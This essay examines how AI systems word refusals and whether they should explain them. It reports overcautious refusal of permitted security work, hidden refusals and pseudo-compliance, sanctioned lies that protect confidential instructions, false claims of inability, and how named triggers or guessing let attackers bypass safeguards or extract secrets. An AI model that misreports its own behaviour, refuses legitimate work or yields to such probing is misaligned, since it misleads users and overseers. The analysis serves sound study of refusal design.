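# Should an AI explain its refusals? Informative and opaque declines when some askers are attackers

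## What can a refusal tell the person refused?

A refusal is an AI system's response that does not deliver what the user asked for. Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer, and many add separate filters that can block a request or cut an answer short. Some refusals are one sentence long, while others include a reason, an offer to do a permitted version of the task, or a way to appeal. It is hard to decide how much a refusal should contain because the same words reach honest users, who want to know what went wrong, and attackers, who can use them to plan their next attempt.

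Suppose a network administrator, checking her own company's systems, asks an AI assistant for a script that scans the office network, lists every device that accepts connections, and tries the manufacturer's default password on each one. This is ordinary maintenance, since a device still on its factory password is easy to break into, but an intruder might ask for the same script. The assistant will write the scan but not the password test. It has five possible replies. The shortest is the first line below, and each longer reply adds the next line.

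| What the line adds | The line |
|---|---|
| The fact of refusal | "I can't help with this request as it stands." |
| The part refused | "The problem is the password test. The scan itself is fine." |
| The ground: the general reason for the refusal | "Automated password testing could help someone break into devices they don't own." |
| The trigger: the specific feature of the request that caused the refusal | "Your script would try passwords on every device it finds, not on a list you supply." |
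| A way forward: what the user can do next | "Your device-management software can probably list machines still on factory settings, and I can help you read its report." |

A refusal can give these parts in any order and leave some out. If it includes the first part, each of the other four can be present or absent, so there are sixteen possible combinations. A message with only the first and last parts gives the administrator a way to finish her job, but an intruder who reads it learns nothing about what triggered the refusal.

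Refusal messages already in use roughly follow this pattern. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The reply was a block message that gave a reason ("violative cyber content") and several ways forward: an application form for people who do security work, a prompt to edit the last message or start a new session, and a command for switching to another model. It did not identify what in the question had looked like an attack.

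Advice on how to proceed can sometimes reveal what triggered a refusal. If the assistant had told the administrator to come back with a list of devices she owns, she could have worked out the trigger from that advice. OpenAI's help page on safety checks suggests that users whose cybersecurity requests fail should narrow the scope, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they do not need. These suggestions also give users a fair hint about what triggers the checks.

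### Bare, explained and hidden refusals

In a bare refusal, the system says only that it is declining. An explained refusal adds a reason, a way forward, or both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, define bare refusals slightly differently, as those that give no substantive reason, and record separately whether a response offers an alternative. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. They call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", since the text is not in the model's voice.

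Anthropic's interface for developers used to work this way. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to expect a code marking the refusal and added, "No additional refusal message is included." The 2026 format, documented in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, can include a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", a one-sentence explanation and, in some cases, the name of another model to try. The sample explanation, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," gives the ground for the refusal but not the trigger. When a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation fields are both empty, and the developer again gets no reason.

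The exception is the category for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, where the ground for refusing is nearly the same as the trigger. Anthropic also lists the kinds of instruction that usually trigger this refusal and tells developers to change the prompt. So people who receive a terse message may find a fuller explanation in public documentation, if they know to look.

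A message can also look like an explanation and still mislead. Some Claude users have seen the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", which most people would take to mean that they had asked for something improper. According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, these blocks generally come from efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material. The error message mentions the filter, but the reason for the block is given on that separate page.

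In a hidden refusal, the system does not comply and does not tell the user. Suppose the administrator receives a script whose password test does nothing, so it runs smoothly and reports no factory passwords. She would conclude that her network was safe. This is worse for her than a bare refusal, after which she would at least know that the job still had to be done.

Hidden refusals can appear without anyone designing them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on models trained against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After training, the models complied less with harmful requests, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions. Some responses drifted to a harmless topic. Others showed what the paper calls pseudo-compliance, appearing to fulfil the request while containing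 no usable instructions, and a large share were disrupted text. The requests in that experiment were harmful, so the users lost nothing they were entitled to. An honest user who received such responses would have no way to tell that the model was refusing.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, forbids Claude from passing off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. Under the same passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be open about the fact that it is not helping but may decide whether to explain why.

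### Who is refusing

The refusal the administrator received could come from the model, a guardrail, or the company restricting her account. Each has different information about why she was refused.

A model that refuses in its own words can draw on the whole conversation. It can separate the scan from the password test and suggest another route that suits her task. It is much less clear whether the model can identify what triggered its refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams typed while defending live systems in a US college competition, and tried to predict from outside the models which requests three of them would refuse. A predictor using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a prompt's meaning, scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Another, using only whether the prompt contained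 attack vocabulary and whether it claimed authorization, scored 0.572. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models had learned a region of meaning close to harmful requests and tended to refuse prompts that fell inside it. If they are right, there may often be no single word or clause that an honest explanation could cite.

A guardrail is a separate component that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes guardrails that block content matching patterns associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a filter produces a category, so a message based on it can give the ground for the refusal but little detail about the user's particular task. Because guardrails also check the model's output, the trigger may be a line in a half-finished answer rather than anything the administrator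 typed. Anthropic instructs developers to discard the partial output when this happens, so she may never see that line.

The company can act on things that are nowhere in the conversation. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems rate as potentially risky in cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI runs additional checks on it. For some models, those checks may then apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may go further with developers and temporarily revoke access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer has not given each user a separate identifier, the whole organization may lose access. The administrator could then get the error code "cyber_policy" because of something a colleague did. For organizations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the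 same code can also mean that a single request looked suspicious, so the code alone does not show which of the two happened.

Companies also decide who gets fewer refusals. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals and organizations that prove their identity and describe their security work get looser safeguards on some models. The lowest tier covers checking one's own infrastructure for vulnerabilities, so the administrator would be a plausible applicant. Anthropic warns, however, that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Daybreak. If an applicant fails its identity verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says support staff cannot "provide details about the checks behind the result". Here the company has the relevant facts and chooses not to share them, whereas a model may have no access to what triggered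 its refusal.

### Who reads the message

Honest users read a refusal to decide whether to reword the request, split it up, appeal, or do the work another way. They may only need to know what they can do next, but a user who suspects a mistake will also want to know why the request was refused, if only to write a sensible appeal.

Many users never see the original refusal message. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, its developers receive the refusal first, and the current version of *Handle streaming refusals* encourages them to write their own user-friendly text. The administrator may therefore be reading text from a developer who knows only the category of the refusal. Developers also need refusals themselves, because a series of refusals can reveal a fault in how their product phrases its requests.

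Programs also receive refusals, and they need different information than people do. Anthropic's format includes a category for programs and a sentence for people, with a warning that the sentence may change and that programs should not rely on its wording. A program can respond to a refusal by sending the request to another model, sometimes a less capable one. Anthropic's interface always records which model answered, but the developer need not show that record to anyone, so a refusal can be explained to the developer and hidden from the administrator. OpenAI says the retry control in its coding product will not silently switch models.

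AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are a harder case. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent cannot rephrase a refused request as a person would, and may leave a system exposed while reporting the task complete. They did not test agents, and the claim looks too strong for software that now retries refused requests automatically. It still holds for an agent whose developer did not plan for refusals, and a refusal without an explanation gives such an agent very little to report to its owner.

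An adaptive attacker revises each attempt based on the last response, so even a bare refusal reveals that the attempt failed. A stated reason may reveal more, depending on whether the attacker can satisfy it by changing how the request looks or only by removing the harm. Developers can also slow attackers down without withholding reasons. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", but only in three categories where it measures few mistaken refusals, which do not include cybersecurity.

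### False refusals

A false refusal is one that blocks a request the system's own rules would allow. Developers acknowledge that these happen. Anthropic notes beside four of its five refusal categories that harmless or beneficial work can trigger them, and OpenAI says its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

The best evidence on people like the administrator comes from the competition data, in which network scanning was one of eight types of task. Campbell and colleagues counted 291 refusals among the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. This should be read as an upper limit, because their automated count included vague, generic answers. On a sample that people also labelled, the automated method classed 50% of responses as refusals, compared with 35% for the human labellers. The three models date from 2024. Some of the 291 refusals may also have been correct,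 since a request can have a legitimate purpose and still break the rules.

If the assistant says only that it can't help, the administrator will probably explain that she runs the network and has permission to test it. In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of requests that contained such a statement and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote those requests to remove the statement but keep the technical task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The explanation therefore made refusal more likely, at least on those models, and users who received a bare refusal had no reason to suspect this.

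Naming the trigger would have solved her problem, but it can also help an attacker. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to collect files likely to hold passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused it but complied when the same request had a different preamble. Security experts judged that the task had limited defensive value without more context. Anyone told that the preamble was the trigger could have changed it and got the models to comply.

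Because systems make such mistakes, a refusal does not reliably mean that the rules forbid the request, which gives an honest user much more to gain from an explanation. But the detail that lets the administrator correct a false refusal may also let an intruder get past a correct one, and the system usually has to word its refusal without being able to distinguish the two.

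## What do AI developers tell their models to say when they refuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and both cover refusals. They differ most over what a model may keep from the user. OpenAI wants the model to give a short reason in most cases but lets it disguise a refusal in a few rare ones. Anthropic lets Claude decide whether to give a reason but does not let it hide that it is declining.

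OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the easier of the two to interpret because its October 2025 version pairs invented requests with replies that OpenAI approves or rejects. These examples show how much the company wants a model to disclose in particular cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The August 18, 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. Neither entry lists a change to the rules on refusing.

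Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) dates from January 2026. Anthropic notes that some models it builds for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

### A short reason in most cases

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, gave a refusal without explanation, "I can't help with that," as the ideal reply to someone asking how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI changed this in September 2025, when it adopted a style it calls safe completion, which it expected to produce "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries".

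In a safe completion, the model briefly explains why it cannot answer in full and then gives whatever help is permitted. OpenAI's example is a request for instructions on lighting fireworks. Its older model o3 treated the request as harmless and answered it in full. GPT-5 explained why it could not fully comply and offered a checklist for dealing with vendors and a circuit template with the numbers left out.

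If the user states an illicit purpose, OpenAI wants the model to give a plain refusal. In every case, the model should avoid preaching and commenting on itself. The phrases to avoid include "unfortunately I can't", although many of the approved replies begin with "Sorry".

The approved replies vary a good deal in how much they reveal. These four examples are sorted by how much each reply adds to the bare fact of refusal:

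| What the user wants | Ground | Trigger | Way forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method for multiplying a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen | None | None | None |
| A way to copy a doctor's signature and speed up an insurance claim | None | None | Help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | None | The letter targets one person and exploits his insecurities | A persuasive letter without the personal targeting |
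| A roommate advertisement that says "No white people" | Discrimination | The racial exclusion | The same advertisement without the exclusion |

OpenAI gives no rule for choosing among these, but one can be inferred. The replies name the part of a request that triggered the refusal when removing that part would also remove the harm. If a user removes the racial exclusion from the advertisement, it no longer discriminates by race, which is what OpenAI wanted. No small edit would make the pathogen question safe, and the reply to it is a bare refusal. The signature question falls in between because the user has a legitimate goal but a bad way of reaching it, and OpenAI counts a bare refusal there as a violation.

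The reason a model gives for refusing can be less exact when the refusal depends on the user's stated intent. In one pair of examples from the Model Spec, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. If the question is plain geometry, the model should do the calculation. If the user wants help building the bomb and buying enough explosive, the model should reply, "Sorry, I can't help with calculating quantities for explosives." But the model would do the same calculation for someone who did not mention building anything, so the refusal is triggered by the user's stated plan to build the bomb.

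In this case, the model could say that it is refusing because the user plans to build a bomb, and an attacker would gain very little. The formula for the volume of a sphere is school mathematics, and OpenAI tells the model to refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the plan, whether or not the information is dangerous. Leaving out the trigger normally makes some sense, because naming it tells the user which words to delete.

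In another of OpenAI's examples, the model has declined to write erotica and the user asks why. OpenAI rejects both a second bare refusal and a lecture on why such restrictions are sensible. In the approved reply, the model attributes the limit to OpenAI's policies without judging the request, mentions that the company has been considering a change, and offers to critique the user's own stories.

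OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions at five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The rule on explaining refusals is a guideline, so a developer can override it implicitly, for instance by making a product's replies always terse. The ban on misleading people is at user level, one level higher, and only explicit instructions can override it. The rule on protecting confidential information is at root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, so it takes priority when explaining a refusal would reveal a secret.

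OpenAI has a stricter disclosure rule for omissions that governments demand. If local law requires the model to leave out something the Model Spec would otherwise allow, the model must say so in every affected response and state what type of information was removed and why. This is a system-level rule, so developers cannot switch it off. OpenAI does not guarantee the same disclosure for its own restrictions, although users have just as much interest in knowing about them.

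The written rules also partly describe behavior that developers are still working toward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes its rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from honesty to tone, so they give only a rough idea of how well the models follow the rules on refusals.

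### When the reason is confidential

Some explanations of refusals would cause harm. OpenAI points out that detailed policies against revealing dangerous information can contain that information. For example, a rule listing the exact steps a model must never describe would help someone looking for those steps. Developers may also want to keep some instructions private. OpenAI tells the model to treat the text of such instructions as confidential by default, and to reveal nothing about their contents when it refuses to discuss them.

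The wording of a refusal can reveal confidential instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company forbids its customer service assistant to share its instructions, whether verbatim or paraphrased. When a customer asks to see them, the approved reply is "I can't do that. Can I help you with something else?" OpenAI rejects a reply saying that the assistant cannot reveal them verbatim or in paraphrase, presumably because that repeats part of the instructions. The assistant may tell the customer that it cannot authorize refunds and that shop staff must approve them, because the company allows it to share that reason. It may not add that the company told it to sound sympathetic while refusing.

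OpenAI gives a milder example of conflict, in which a developer has told its assistant to answer only in metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal because the model could easily be useful. It also rejects giving the distance as 150 million kilometres without comment, because the user wouldn't know that the model had set aside part of the question. The approved reply begins "I can't answer in miles" and then gives the distance in kilometres. The user learns which part was refused and gets a figure they can convert, but isn't told that the restriction came from the developer's instruction.

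This example matters less than the rule behind it, since little is at stake and anyone can see that kilometres are not miles. Under the Model Spec, when instructions materially change an answer, the model must not quietly apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless whoever wrote them has explicitly marked them confidential. On a literal reading, the developer could make the silent answer acceptable by adding the word "confidential" to the instruction.

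For instructions marked in that way, OpenAI will even let the model lie, because it worries that users could reconstruct a secret by guessing. Suppose the secret instruction is "Never use the word delve", and the model answers ordinary questions but refuses whenever a guess comes close. Each refusal then confirms a guess. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, guessing the whole five-word sentence at once could take up to 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, attempts. Guessing one word at a time and watching for refusals takes at most 5 × 10,000, or 50,000, attempts, which a program could easily make.

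The simplest defence is to refuse whether or not the user's guess is right. If a user asks whether the instructions include "delve", the model should decline even if the word isn't there, so that the user learns nothing from the refusal. This stops working when the user asks something the model would normally answer, such as whether it recognizes the phrase "Never use the word", because a refusal would stand out. In OpenAI's approved reply, the model suggests that the phrase could come from a guideline or a longer quotation and asks for more context, which OpenAI labels a lie of omission. If the user then demands a yes or no on whether the model has seen the phrase recently, the approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI labels a lie of commission.

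OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. It calls lying a last resort and expects the need to lie to be extremely rare in normal use. Its limits on lying are not entirely consistent. One passage allows a lie to protect explicitly confidential instructions or when a user is clearly acting in bad faith. Another forbids lying to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential, and makes no exception for bad faith.

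The permission also extends beyond instructions. In another example, a user describes a procedure for combining three unnamed chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for it, hoping to confirm that it produces a weapon. A refusal would confirm this, so OpenAI rejects it and approves a reply in which the model claims not to know of any use and suggests that the procedure sounds like an industrial process. This is a hidden refusal, since the model withholds an answer and pretends to have none.

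It is also the example in which an open refusal would help an attacker most. But an honest user who found the procedure in a relative's old notebook and asked whether it was dangerous would be falsely reassured. The model could avoid the lie by declining to assess any unfamiliar chemical procedure, even a harmless one, and advising the user to treat it as hazardous. It would then refuse many more harmless requests, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about a danger.

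### Anthropic's rule for Claude

In Anthropic's much shorter passage on declining, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude need not share its reasons "if it deems this prudent", but should behave as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". A conscientious objector openly refuses to take part, rather than joining in and secretly doing the job badly.

The rule also covers partial help. If Claude wrote the network administrator's scan but left out the password test, it would have to tell her that the test was missing, but not why. Under OpenAI's default, the model would also give her a short reason. She might learn less from Claude about why it refused, but if Claude followed the rule, she could be more confident that a script presented as complete was complete.

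In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that it cares so much about honesty because, as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, both about the world and about the AIs themselves. When a model hides a refusal by presenting a deliberately weakened answer as its best work, it misleads the user about itself, and the user usually has no independent way to check.

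Anthropic's passage does not define when withholding a reason is prudent, so Claude has to judge whether a reason would help the administrator more than an intruder. It also makes no exception for cases where the refusal itself gives something away. Taken literally, it means Claude would openly decline the question about the three chemicals, which would confirm the attacker's guess. Mowshowitz thinks that being open about holding back is a good rule for people as well. When a refusal would be revealing, people can rely on professional habits, as a doctor does by never commenting on other patients. A model would need a similar habit of refusing a whole class of questions.

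### Should a refusal ever be hidden?

The argument for hiding refusals is that an adaptive attacker learns even from a bare refusal that an attempt has failed. A convincing but useless answer hides the failure, and the attacker may take a long time to discover it, especially if testing the answer requires laboratory work. Some social platforms have similarly reduced a post's visibility without telling its author.

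But a system that hides its refusals also hides the mistaken ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and 999 honest ones. If every flagged request then received a fake answer, the developer would deceive about ten honest users for each attacker. These numbers are invented, but when attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more honest people than attackers.

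The deception would also harm honest users more than attackers. An attacker expects resistance and can test an answer, ask the question in several ways or compare the replies of different models. Testing code may take seconds. An honest user like the administrator has no reason to run such checks. Once people know that a developer fakes some answers, they have reason to doubt all the others. Attackers who hear about the tactic will also know to check, so it protects less and less while continuing to harm honest users.

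The case for hiding a refusal therefore looks weak for ordinary requests for help. A hidden refusal differs from a bare one only in concealing that the attempt failed, and it does this by giving honest users false information. The guessing problem is different because the fact of refusal may itself be the secret. OpenAI's permission for its models to lie is easiest to defend when the secret is something like a banned word, since an honest user loses little by not knowing about it, and much harder to defend when the secret is that a chemical procedure is dangerous.

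### When another model answers

Some products respond to a flagged request by passing it to a different model. This may not look like a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but the model the user chose didn't write it. The published rules fit such cases poorly. OpenAI explains in its March 2026 article that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A model can therefore follow every rule on honesty while another part of the product switches models without telling the user.

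ChatGPT did something like this with sensitive conversations. By October 2025, OpenAI was automatically routing the sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. On October 3, OpenAI announced that it would instead route these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, for users who had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. The company wrote that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

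Users were told of the switch only if they asked, and those who did not suspect one had no reason to ask. OpenAI had trained the new version to recognize distress and reported that it did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions. The aim was to help the user better, so it would be unfair to call the result a deliberately weakened answer. The switch would probably be acceptable under Anthropic's test, which is whether the answer falls short of the best available help. But under the Model Spec, the model should be forthright about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", and a change of model in the middle of a painful conversation could easily be both. Perhaps the best argument for not announcing the switch is that a notice linking it to the user's distress might make that distress worse. A small label with the model's name would avoid this.

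The coding products have been more open about how they handle flagged cybersecurity requests. Claude Code's block message left it to Helton to change models, and OpenAI rules out silently switching models when a user of its coding product retries. In both cases the user knows that something has happened and can judge the next answer accordingly.

The weak point is products built by other companies, whose developers can pass a refused request to a weaker model without telling the user. Suppose this happens to the administrator's request, and the weaker model writes the best scan it can, but the scan misses half her devices. Neither model has broken Anthropic's rule, because the first openly declined to the developer's software and the second didn't deliberately give a worse answer. But she gets a poorer answer that looks like the best the model she chose could do. Naming the model that answered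 would correct this, and would give an intruder little more information than a bare refusal does.

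## What reasons do models give, and are they the real ones?

Developers mostly ask their models to give a short reason for refusing. Li and colleagues sorted the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and found that the models usually gave an ethical reason. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm and came from two public collections, one built to test refusals and one of real chatbot conversations. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen.

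The researchers coded each response in three layers. The first records what the model actually did, since a response can state a refusal and then comply. For responses that did not comply, the second records the main reason and the third records the wording, such as apologies, criticism of the request and offers of other help. Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5.5 coded the full set. Its label for the main reason matched the human label in 72 of 77 refusals.

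The models refused in their own words 77% of the time, for these reasons:

| Reason given | Typical wording | Share of refusals | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | The user |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% | Nobody in particular |
| Policy | "My guidelines won't allow me" | 6% | The company |
| Inability | The model lacks the information, tools or access | 1% | The model |

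The last column follows from research on how people account for their own behavior. If the assistant tells the network administrator that password testing could help someone break into devices they don't own, it treats her request as the problem. If it says its guidelines don't allow password testing, she can disagree with the guidelines without having to defend herself.

The 6% figure for policy probably understates how often models mention their rules, because when a response gave several reasons, the coders counted only the one closest to the words of refusal.

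The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Two Llama models from 2024 also mostly gave none. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy most often, in 21% of refusals.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to 0–4%. (The early Anthropic model, Claude Opus 3, was not one of the 16.) Qwen3-32B still apologized in 61%. None of the 16 models hedged a refusal with something like "I don't think I can do this."

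Li and colleagues did not test whether the reasons were faithful, meaning that they matched what caused the refusals. Because every prompt was harmful, an ethical reason usually described the request fairly, but it could still be the wrong explanation for the refusal. For example, a doorman might turn a drunk man away because he isn't on the guest list, but tell him it's because he is drunk. The man is drunk, but he would have been turned away sober too.

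### When a filter made the decision

A model has no access to the reason for a refusal made by a separate filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the filters for its Fable 5 model as smaller AI systems that run alongside the model. The company's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes blocks by these filters from refusals by the model itself, but developers receive the same "refusal" signal for both. A product that ignores the category sent with the signal can easily present a filter's decision as the model's own.

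Suppose the administrator then asks the assistant why it refused. The model has no record of the filter's reasoning. It may not have her request either, because in 2025 Anthropic told developers to remove or rewrite a refused message before continuing the conversation. Any reason the model gives will be a guess, and she has no way to tell it from a real explanation.

The model's guess about the cause could easily be wrong. Anthropic says the Fable 5 checks review everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services, so content the user never typed can cause a block. If the administrator uploads a log containing an intruder's commands and asks for a summary, the log may be what triggers the block. The model would probably look first at what she wrote, and she might then reword her question several times for no reason.

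Filters can also block requests that there is no sensible reason to block. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. A model asked to justify that switch could write a plausible paragraph about biological weapons, but the real explanation is that Anthropic deliberately made the filter broad and it caught a harmless question.

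### "I can't" and "I won't"

"I can't" may mean that someone is unable to do something or has decided not to, so Li and colleagues counted "I can't help with that" as giving no reason. Explicit claims of inability were rare (19 of 2,461 refusals), but some such claims are false.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines a long dialogue in which a model sometimes declared that a task was "not functionally possible". The paper compares these refusals with the tasks the model completed normally. It looks for a pattern it calls learned incapacity, in which the model repeatedly refuses tasks in sensitive domains but does similar ones without trouble elsewhere. The only evidence is the conversation, which can show that the model was able to do similar work, but not what caused it to say otherwise.

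Campbell and colleagues give a simpler example, similar to the administrator's problem. A student asked Llama-3.3-70B for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. The model replied, "I can't assist with that request." The researchers then changed the stated purpose from training "cyber athletes" for a competition to improving the team's skills for a challenge, without changing the technical task. This time the model supplied an outline of the program, so it had been able to help with the first request.

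The difference matters because the two meanings call for different responses. A user who thinks the model lacks information will supply it, and one who thinks it lacks the skill will look for another tool, but neither would think to appeal the refusal.

### When wording caused the refusal

A model may also refuse because of how a request is phrased and then cite a principle as the reason. The best evidence that phrasing matters comes from the 2,390 competition requests. Campbell and colleagues searched them for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest.

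Claiming authorization did not remove the effect of attack vocabulary. Among requests with attack vocabulary, models refused 50.0% of those that claimed authorization and 28.7% of those that did not. The 50.0% figure is weak evidence because it represents only about five refusals. The published percentages imply that about 120 requests contained an attack word and about ten of those claimed authorization.

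The larger comparison also has a weakness, because it compares different requests by different students, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent. Someone who writes "payload" is more likely to be analysing malware, and models refused 34.3% of malware tasks and none of the log analysis tasks. The rewriting experiment doesn't settle the matter, since its instructions were to remove claims of authorization and keep the attack vocabulary. The words probably raise the refusal rate, but some of the gap must come from the tasks.

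If a model refuses a request because of its overall similarity to harmful ones, as Campbell and colleagues infer, an ethical reason for the refusal is partly faithful. The model has responded to something related to harm, but it hasn't established that this request would cause any. It could accurately say "this resembles requests that are often harmful," but "this would be harmful" implies a judgment that it may never have made.

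Models can also discuss the right considerations without acting on them. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used the AI model Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,290 cases in which someone wants help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose it, or the person had a good reason to break it. Across 18 model configurations, models declined to help in 75.4% of these cases. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed.

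This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false. A model could doubt a rule and still decline because breaking it could get the user into legal trouble. The AI judge that scored the responses also credited models with more of this discussion than human reviewers did. And the discussion may have had some influence on whether models helped, since they helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and only 4.2% of requests to evade good ones. But a user who read the model's thoughts on the rule would often have wrongly expected help.

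The timing of refusals is another reason to suspect that models explain their decisions only after making them. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without written reasoning must decide whether to refuse before it produces the first word of its reply. The explanation in that reply can't have caused the decision. It may still describe the cause correctly, just as a person can accurately explain a decision made a minute ago.

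Unlike other models, reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open reasoning models and found that when they fixed the chain of thought, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine the choice. The written reasoning is part of the cause of these models' choices, so a refusal that summarized it honestly would be more likely to be faithful.

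### A shared internal direction

Models refuse some questions because answering would be unsafe and others because they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether the same internal process produces both kinds of refusal.

The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, a model should refuse two prompts, one because it asks about something fictional or unverifiable and the other because it asks for something real but sensitive. The remaining two are near-copies, edited so that the model should answer. For example, a set might ask four times how to find a phone number, changing only whose number it is.

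For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reply. They subtracted the activity for the answerable copy from the activity for the refused prompt and averaged the differences over all the sets. This gives one direction for lack-of-knowledge refusals, *d*<sub>K</sub>, and one for safety refusals, *d*<sub>S</sub>. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

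At the layer where the directions were closest, the cosine between them was 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models tested, so the two kinds of refusal share a main direction but are not the same. When the researchers translated the shared direction into vocabulary, it favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about availability and uncertainty. This difference became pronounced only in the model's final layers.

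Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the model commits to refusing before it specifies the grounds. They also added the type-specific part of each direction to a model's activity while it was responding. In their published example, one addition made the refusal to the same request sound more like a lack of knowledge, and the other made it sound more like a safety concern.

The experiment shows that a model's decision to refuse and the reason it gives are partly separable. A model could therefore refuse for one reason and state another, which would help explain false claims of inability. But the experiment doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use, where nobody is altering the model's activity. Every layer contained a weaker signal of which kind of refusal was under way, so the reason the model finally gives may well accurately reflect something it represented much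 earlier.

The test was also fairly easy. It included only prompts that all six models handled as intended, and the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The administrator wants to know which part of her request led to the refusal, which is a much finer distinction than telling "I don't know" from "this is unsafe."

### Can models report their own reasons?

Models are fairly good at predicting whether they will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) showed four models 300 requests and their paraphrases, asked them to predict whether they would refuse each one, and then made the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

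Accuracy in predicting refusals fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where false refusals are probably most common. The models differed in how well they recognized when they might be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest level of confidence, it was right 98.3% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 made 80% of its mistakes at that level. A model can predict a refusal without knowing what causes it, so these results set a fairly generous upper limit on self-knowledge.

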